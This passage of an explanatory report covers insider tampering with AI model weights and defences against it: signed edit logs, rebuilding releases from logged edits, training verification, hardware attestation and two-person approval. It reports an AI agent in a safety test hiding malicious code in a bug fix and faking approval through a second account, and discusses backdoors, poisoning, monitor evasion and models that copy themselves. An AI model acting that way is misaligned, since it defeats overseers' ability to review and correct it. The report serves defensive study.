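- *H* is the hash function, and *rᵢ* is the record of edit number *i*.
- *cᵢ* is the hash of the checkpoint after the edit.
- *eᵢ* is the edit itself, such as the column and row vectors of a rank-one edit.
- *bᵢ* is the approved brief for the edit.

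The developer signs every record. Each record depends on the one before it, so altering an old record would change all the later ones. An insider who could replace and re-sign all of them could still rewrite the history. To prevent this, the developer should store the latest record somewhere the insider cannot overwrite it, such as a public log.

Frequent editing makes signing more routine. A company with 500 edits a year will probably have an automated job sign them, which may sign whatever reaches it through the normal process. The log then identifies the job and not the person behind the change, unless the company records that person separately.

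### Recomputing a release from its edits

Editability may also help the checker. If a release consists of a trusted base model and a log of small edits, anyone who has both can rebuild the release and subtract it from the one in service:

E = W_release − (W_base + u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ)

Each *uvᵀ* is a logged rank-one edit to the matrix. Apart from rounding, any remainder *E* is a change that nobody logged. C2PA's guidance does not describe checking for this remainder, and no published signing scheme seems to include it, so the argument for the check is based on how edits and hashes work.

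In the earlier two-by-two example, the base matrix was the identity and the logged edit produced a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the released matrix has rows (1, 0.3) and (1, 1). The remainder is 0.3 in the first row, second column and zero elsewhere, so the checker knows there is an unlogged change and where it is.

The check takes little storage or computation. The 20,000 numbers that describe a rank-one edit to a 4,000 by 16,000 matrix take up 40 kilobytes at two bytes each. A log of 500 such edits would be about 20 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a checkpoint with 8 billion weights. Rebuilding the matrix from the log would take roughly 32 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a minute. Repeating the training run that produced the model would take about as much computation as the original run.

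#### Rounding differences

A rebuilt model could differ slightly from the release even if everyone was honest, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of operations affects the rounding. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which adding 10.02, about 13.1628 and 0.2 in two different orders produces two different 16-bit results. Graphics processors (GPUs) of different types add long lists of numbers in different orders, so, as *Hawkeye* (2026) notes, even a correct repetition may not match the original bit for bit.

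Rank-one edits should largely avoid the problem, because each entry of *uvᵀ* is a single product rather than a long sum. If the developer applies the edits in the logged order, at a stated precision and with a fixed rounding rule, a checker who does the same should get an identical file and can compare hashes. The log has to contain the vectors themselves, because a checker who had only the request would have to run the editing method again, and the search for the new output might end at slightly different numbers.

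Where an exact match is impossible, the checker has to allow some tolerance, but a separate tolerance for each weight would be too loose. If every entry in that 4,000 by 16,000 matrix may be off by 0.0001, a rank-one remainder with a strength of 0.8 would pass. If the remainder were only random rounding errors of the same size, its strongest component would be about 0.01. The checker should therefore measure the remainder's strongest component as well as its individual entries.

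#### Fine-tuned releases

The scheme works less well for fine-tuning. A developer can still log and subtract the two thin matrices of an adapter, or the entire weight difference of a full fine-tune, and *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof that logged weight differences match the step from a base model to a fine-tuned one. But the subtraction shows only that the release contains the logged change, not that the approved data produced it, so a backdoor trained into the fine-tune would leave no remainder. Like any comparison with an earlier version, the check also assumes that the base model is trustworthy.

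#### False entries in the log

An insider could also log a malicious edit under an innocent description. The signatures would be valid, and the log would account for every change to the weights. But the edit would be recorded separately, with its stated purpose and the account that signed it, so a reviewer could examine its weight difference or question the model about the subject it was meant to change. The insider would have to either leave a weight change unexplained or put the evidence in the log, which helps the developer if someone reviews the log.

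CoSAI's answer to false claims is that people who discover one should trust its author less in future. That may deter a supplier who wants repeat business, but it may not deter an insider, who may need to deceive the company only once.

### Verifying a training run

To find out whether a fine-tune came from the declared data, a checker must repeat at least part of the training or obtain a proof that it happened as described. *OVIG* (2026) points out that behavioural tests can't establish this, because a model may perform well even if the trainer departed from the agreed procedure.

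An auditor can't always check a training run by repeating it. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck* that two honest runs from different random starting points end with different weights, so there is no single correct result to compare with. Even with the same starting point and data, different GPUs produce different weights. Srivastava and colleagues solved the GPU problem for small models by having the trainer record certain rounding decisions, which the auditor copies. Both parties store hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, where each hash summarises those below it. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run, but if the final hashes differ, the two parties can then find the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints.

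Checking random pieces is cheaper. Nguyen and colleagues divide a run into short segments, which are reproducible apart from rounding. The trainer commits to hashes of the checkpoints before learning which segments the checker will repeat. The chance of catching fabricated segments is at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

where *s* is the share of segments that are fabricated and *k* is the number checked. If a tenth are fabricated, checking 30 gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. In tests on three small networks, the full system wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest runs.

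Repeating a random sample of training segments works well against someone who skips much of the training, but an insider may need to corrupt only one segment. If a run has 10,000 segments and the checker repeats 100, the chance of choosing the corrupted one is 1 per cent.

More frequent records make tampering between updates harder. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's software writes a signed record of every update, containing a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. Each record links to the previous one, and the system repeats about 1 per cent of updates to check them. In tests, it detected nearly all attacks that added, removed or replaced enough data to poison a model. Attempts to alter the weights without changing the fingerprint succeeded only when the changes were too small to matter.

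Those attacks were spread evenly over many updates. By the same arithmetic, a single false update would escape being repeated 99 times in 100 if nothing else exposed it. The fast version of the system also relies on a disguised program that the trainer must not be able to copy or alter. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that this is an engineering assumption, and an insider who controls the training machines would be well placed to try to copy or alter the program.

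Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *PoTS* to detect tampering by insiders. A supervisor repeats every training step on the declared data, retraining only the last layers, and compares the result with the trainer's. Because every step is checked, detection does not depend on sampling the one that was tampered with. They report reliable detection when at least 10 per cent of the examples in a batch were poisoned, a much higher share than a backdoor needs over a whole training run.

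A trainer can produce a cryptographic proof that a training step followed the stated procedure. Anyone can then verify the proof quickly, without repeating the step or seeing the weights or data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one LoRA step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU. At that rate, proving a 1,000-step fine-tune would take about one and a half to three days.

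| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random segments (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining, mostly for the checker's own reference run |
| Exact repetition (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights | A second full run |
| Last layers of every step (Seddik and colleagues) | 1.5 billion weights | About a third of the training time |
| Signed record of every update (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
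| Cryptographic proof (reviewed by Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion weights, adapters only | About 1,000 times the training step |

Rebuilding a release from logged edits would take far less computing power than any of these, and the amount would depend on the edits, not on how long the original training took. Verifying training also has a weakness that more computing power would not fix. Seddik and colleagues state that their check cannot detect an attack if the trainer truthfully declares the data used. If somebody slips a poisoned example into the approved dataset, the training will still pass the check, because it did follow the record.

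### Which weights the server is running

A signature on a model file doesn't prove that the server is running that file. An insider with access to deployment could load another model after the signature check, or disable the check. Hardware attestation is meant to expose this. Some processors can run software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a hash of the software they loaded at launch. A checker can trace that signature to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes for one current range of chips.

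The hardware's confirmation identifies the serving program but not necessarily the model. To identify the model too, *Attestable Audit* (2026) has the serving program hash the weights as it loads them and include the result in the signed evidence. The checker can trust that hash because the program's source code is open and the hardware has confirmed which program is running. A developer with a signed chain of edits could then compare the reported hash with the latest entry.

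*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the base model together with its adapter and ties each answer to that hash and to the system prompt. This would expose a swapped adapter or an unauthorised prompt change, such as those xAI reported for Grok.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by under 7 per cent and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. It adds that these environments were designed to withstand attackers who control other software on the machine, so they protect less well against someone who can physically tamper with the hardware. Srivastava and colleagues warn that users lose all the guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

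The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE, uses attestation to decide who receives a model's weights. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the model's owner can limit access to approved serving programs. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

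Attestation also depends on a list of approved hashes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that an outdated list weakens the evidence. A developer that edits its model every day has to update the list just as often. An insider who can add an entry to the list can get an altered model approved without tampering with the hardware.

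## Two-person control over changes to a model

Signing keys, stored checkpoints and edit logs, like the list of approved hashes, offer little protection if a single insider can change them. The usual safeguard is two-person control, a rule that no one can make a sensitive change without a second person's approval.

The best-known version of two-person control comes from the handling of nuclear weapons. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The US military's definition of the rule requires two people to be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. That is hard to achieve with AI models, because hardly anyone can look at altered weights and see that something is wrong.

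### The software version

In July 2023 Anthropic proposed applying two-person control to AI in a post called "Frontier Model Security". Employees would have no standing access to the systems that build and run the most advanced models. Anyone who needed access would ask a colleague, give a business reason and receive access for a limited time.

Anthropic adopted a version of this for model weights in 2025. As Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes it, a request goes through four steps:

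1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for needing the weights.
3. A second person approves or refuses the request when it is made.
4. If the request succeeds, the access ends automatically after a set period.

An attacker who takes over one employee's account is then less likely to reach the weights, and the security team has fewer sessions to watch. The system also needs logs that the requester can't alter. Otherwise an insider could get approval for one task, do another and delete the record.

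These steps control who gets access, but not what they do with it. An engineer who receives two hours of write access to fix one fact could also plant a second one. To prevent this, someone else has to approve the finished change before the model goes into service, as software companies do with code. Anthropic separately requires extra reviews for some code changes in repositories that contain weights or security systems, and its engineers must sign their changes cryptographically.

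### Which insiders the policies cover

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
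| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which would mean they can stop insiders. Anthropic doesn't claim this for itself. Its February 2026 risk report puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, the company's current standard for its most capable models.

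A "sophisticated" insider here is anyone, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. Every employee who could edit a checkpoint directly is therefore out of scope, including everyone entitled to use the two-person request system. Only "basic" insiders, who have no such access, are in scope.

The exclusion used to be narrower. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) shows that before May 2025 the company explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's risk report, Anthropic kept the wider exclusion in that report and added that no leading developer can yet stop such insiders. The controls still apply to these employees, but Anthropic doesn't claim they would be enough.

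Other developers' commitments are harder to compare. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy that safeguards should withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". The passage they quote from Google DeepMind's framework is about AI models that undermine human control, not employees. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including models that sabotage systems or copy themselves to outside systems.

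The most demanding standard is a recommendation for the whole industry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It applies once AI can replace a developer's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Developers should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says this argument must account for unauthorised changes to models, and that the controls should cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

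Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard on its own. But in an amended securities filing in November 2026, it said it had reached the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Under its own recommendation, developers that have reached the threshold should already have these controls.

Anthropic's own plan relies more on detection. In its October 2026 safety roadmap, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. One stated purpose is to make sure nobody has manipulated the training of its models. The company aims to tighten security more broadly by July 2027.

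### Theft and alteration

Most of these measures were designed to stop people stealing weights. Banerjee and Aarne use a standard distinction in computer security between confidentiality (keeping information secret) and integrity (keeping it uncorrupted). RAND's levels concern confidentiality, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent scale for integrity. Anthropic likewise defines its ASL-3 security standard by how well it protects weights from theft.

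Policy may be starting to treat the two equally. In a framework for legislation published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) lists malicious modification of a model's weights beside theft of the weights as a "critical safety incident". But a control that works against one may do nothing against the other:

| Control | Against theft | Against alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave the network | Slow down anyone copying out terabytes of weights | No use, because the altered model never has to leave |
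| Rules on where weights may be stored | Keep copies inside the company | No use, because the altered file can sit where the original did |
| Second person's approval for access to weights | Stops a lone thief | Stops a lone editor from getting in, but not an approved one from making a different edit |
| Second person's review of code | Helps a little | Covers changes to the programs that train and serve the model |
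| Hash check before loading | No use | Exposes a file that nobody approved |

Anthropic calls its limits on outgoing data the most unusual of its controls. They work because models are so large, but they don't help against edits, which can be tiny.

Model weights are in one respect easier to protect from tampering than from theft. Many systems need permission to read the weights because a server has to read them to run the model, but hardly any need to change a finished release. A developer can keep released checkpoints in storage that doesn't allow overwriting, and treat every edit as a new file that needs its own approval. An insider would then have to get the new file approved or interfere with the system that decides which file to load.

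Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all the text that its models produce and receive internally, which has exposed one rare, harmless fault. A working version would reveal if someone had swapped the model, but it would not catch a harmful model that somebody had approved.

### Two unapproved changes to Grok

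The clearest public cases of unapproved changes by insiders involve a system prompt. In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction telling the chatbot Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could get Grok to show its prompt, and they soon found and shared the instruction. A senior xAI engineer said the employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

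On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

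xAI already had a review rule in May, but somebody was able to change the live prompt without following it. A rule like this needs software that refuses any change without a second approval.

The prompt was probably the easiest part of Grok to edit, and it was also the easiest to read. Anyone who saw the February instruction could understand it, and the May instruction produced replies so strange that people could tell something was wrong without seeing it. Both changes were crude, and they became known because people noticed them, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone would notice a careful change to the weights.

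### What a second approver can judge

An approver who is asked to sign off on replacing one 16-gigabyte file with another can confirm that a colleague requested the change, that the colleague was allowed to request it, and that the new file is the one the testers examined. The approver can't tell what the change does by looking at the file, so the approval confirms little more than that somebody requested it.

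Other kinds of change are easier to judge:

| Change | What the approver can read | What the approver can check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The whole text | Whether every line matches the request | Harmless-looking words with an unexpected effect |
| Logged edit of one fact | The subject, the old and new answers, and the two vectors | Whether only that edit was made, and how the model now answers questions about the subject | A false "correction" that the approver believes |
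| Adapter | The training examples | How the model behaves with and without it | A backdoor with a trigger that no test contains |
| Full fine-tune | The training examples and a summary of the weight difference | Test results, and a comparison with a clean repeat of the training | A backdoor or secret loyalty mixed into the approved data |

A single-fact edit changes the weights, but a second person can still check most of it. For a ROME edit, a program can confirm that only one matrix has changed, and by a rank-one difference. It can also check the row vector, which should point in the direction *C⁻¹k*, where *k* is the key for the subject and *C* summarises the keys already in use. The program computes this direction for the subject named in the request and compares it with the logged vector. If the request was to correct who the chancellor of Germany is, but the edit responded to a different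 name, the two directions would probably differ noticeably.

The approver would then ask the edited model about the chancellor and about related facts. This takes minutes, and the approver doesn't need to understand the rest of the weights. The developer would need to keep the key, *C* and the lead-in texts used to compute the key where the requester can't alter them. This check is an inference from how ROME works, and no developer appears to have described using it.

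Nothing comparable exists for a full fine-tune, where the approver depends on tools that sometimes fail. Bulut's reviewer, for example, caught most of the backdoored full fine-tunes from a summary of the weight difference, but none of the backdoored adapters. Reading the training examples helps if the backdoor is visible in them, but not if the engineer trained on something else, so the approver also needs evidence that the approved data produced the file.

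The approver also needs evidence from a source other than the engineer who made the change. If that engineer also runs the tests and writes the summary, the approver is only approving the engineer's account of the change. An AI developer can avoid this by running the tests in an automated job that the engineer can't alter, and by using a statement of intent written before the work began.

A developer could make more changes reviewable by requiring engineers to use the simplest method that works, such as a logged edit instead of a new fine-tune to correct a fact. This wouldn't stop an insider with a good reason to run a full fine-tune, but reviewers would have fewer fine-tunes to examine.

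### Collusion

Two-person control fails if the two people collude, or if one person controls both accounts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute saw an AI agent try the second approach in tests with the usual safeguards removed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the agent proposed a change to a real open-source project that hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, then used another account it controlled to make the change look approved. Inside a company, physical security keys make it harder for one person to control two accounts, because each account is tied to a key that one employee should be carrying.

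Real accomplices are harder to stop. One remedy is to have the system choose the approver at random. An insider with one accomplice among 100 possible approvers could always send the request to the accomplice if allowed to choose, but random selection reduces the chance of reaching them to 1 per cent. If the insider could withdraw the request and try again 50 times, the chance would rise to about 40 per cent, so the log should also record withdrawn requests, and somebody should ask about them.

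The second person may also be deceived or threatened. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether they train staff to recognise manipulation and coercion, and whether employees who think somebody is targeting them can report it confidentially. They also recommend security tests in which the insider has help from a foreign intelligence service.

The law may deter some people, but Banerjee and Aarne find it unclear which cases it covers. US economic espionage law plainly applies if a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably rely on a computer fraud law, and as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether that law covers employees who use their authorized access to corrupt a model.

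### Approval by habit

People who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop looking closely. At Anthropic, coding agents usually have to ask an employee before running a command that isn't on that employee's approved list. In its February 2026 report, the company judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, and thought the likely reason was that reviewers nearly always find nothing malicious and so become less careful. Most users also let the agents make code changes without asking.

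These employees were checking AI agents, but there is little reason to expect people to check a trusted colleague's request more carefully. Suppose an approver reads one request in ten carefully and notices 80 per cent of the bad changes in those, and so stops 8 per cent of all bad changes. Adding a second approver with the same habits would raise this only to about 15 per cent, whereas one approver who read every request carefully would stop 80 per cent.

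The usual remedy is to let software do the routine part. Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. It also uses a language model to monitor its coding agents for harmful actions. In early 2026 this monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Software filtered these further, and a researcher then read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a pilot test, the monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 subtle attacks, but the attacks were artificial and the test did not include the later filter.

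An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but an insider might tamper with it too. Delaney and colleagues advise developers to assess whether they can trust any AI model they use as a safeguard against other AI models. The same advice applies when an AI model reviews an employee's work.

Checks that never find anything are also hard to keep going. Anthropic used to examine a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards for conflicts with the principles it trains Claude to follow. It stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later repeat on a sample also found nothing. Stopping was a reasonable way to save staff time if the data was clean. But a check that could not detect poisoned data would also have found nothing. To know which explanation was right, the company would need to test the check on data it had poisoned itself.

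### Emergency access

Companies usually keep a way to bypass their own controls in emergencies, because waiting for a second person could make an outage worse. These temporary exceptions risk becoming permanent. For almost a year, until April 2026, the outside contractors who rate Anthropic's models used them without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

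That was a gap in protection against misuse, and nobody altered a model. But an exception to two-person control could last just as long if it also disabled the log. Each exception should expire automatically, alert someone other than the person using it, and leave logging on. When Anthropic introduced its 2025 controls, it listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its remaining tasks.

For model weights, the emergency exception to two-person control can be very narrow. When a new version causes problems, the quickest fix is usually to restore the previous one, as OpenAI did in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o was excessively flattering. One person could safely be allowed to restore a checkpoint that two people had already approved, but deploying new weights would still require two people, even in an emergency.

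### Executives who can overrule the check

A second approver offers little protection against a chief executive who can dismiss them. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence of what can happen when powerful people are accountable to no one. They worry most about a period of sudden AI progress, when an executive might be tempted to give a very capable model a secret loyalty.

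Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. Employees can report violations anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer in charge of the policy. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, which would make a false statement in one harder to hide. But the chief executive and that officer normally make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable.

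Outside reviewers are more independent. Anthropic's policy bars them from having a financial interest in the company, and it requires a full outside review when a report covers models past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. The company has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, with more access than outsiders usually get. Reviewers can report a suspected problem afterwards, but they can't block a change to the weights.

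A stronger arrangement would require one of the two approvals to come from someone the executives can't dismiss, such as a person appointed by an outside body. This would slow releases, and it would work only if the software enforced it and the executives couldn't order an engineer to switch it off. Anthropic recommends that controls cover the chief executive, which seems to call for something like this, but the company doesn't say how to do it.

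### What developers should report

Outsiders can't judge any of these arrangements without information from the developer. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers give regulators evidence about whether an insider could cause harm, whether anyone is likely to try, and whether they would get the chance.

| Question | Evidence requested |
|---|---|
| Means | How much more internal models help with weapons or cyberattacks than public ones do; whether they refuse harmful requests from employees |
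| Motive | Background checks for high-risk jobs; violations of security rules; how the company handles worrying behaviour and how many people it has flagged |
| Opportunity | Who can use, fine-tune or handle the weights of each model; logging and detection of unusual use; approval by more than one person for sensitive operations; security tests and past breaches |

They want this evidence in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of the defences would help a dishonest employee. Developers would update the annex at least every three months, and within 14 days if something seriously undermined their case that the model was safe to use internally. The public would therefore see little of the evidence. Even the public versions of Anthropic's reports, which are unusually detailed, leave out some of the company's caveats about these controls. In August 2026 Anthropic withheld caveats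 on six of its ten main security controls without saying which six.

The list is better suited to misuse and theft than to tampering. A regulator would learn from it how many people can change the weights and whether a second person has to approve, but not how often approvers notice a bad change. For AI models that might misbehave, Delaney and colleagues ask for a more direct test, in which the developer builds a deliberately harmful model and checks whether its safeguards detect the model. A developer could test its human approvers similarly by having a trusted team submit altered checkpoints through the normal process and counting how many get approved.

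Banerjee and Aarne recommend something similar, run by outsiders. They want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies would test developers' security and private companies would try to poison the developers' models. If the exercises included people with ordinary employee access, the organisers could measure how often a second approver stops an insider. No developer appears to have published such a figure.
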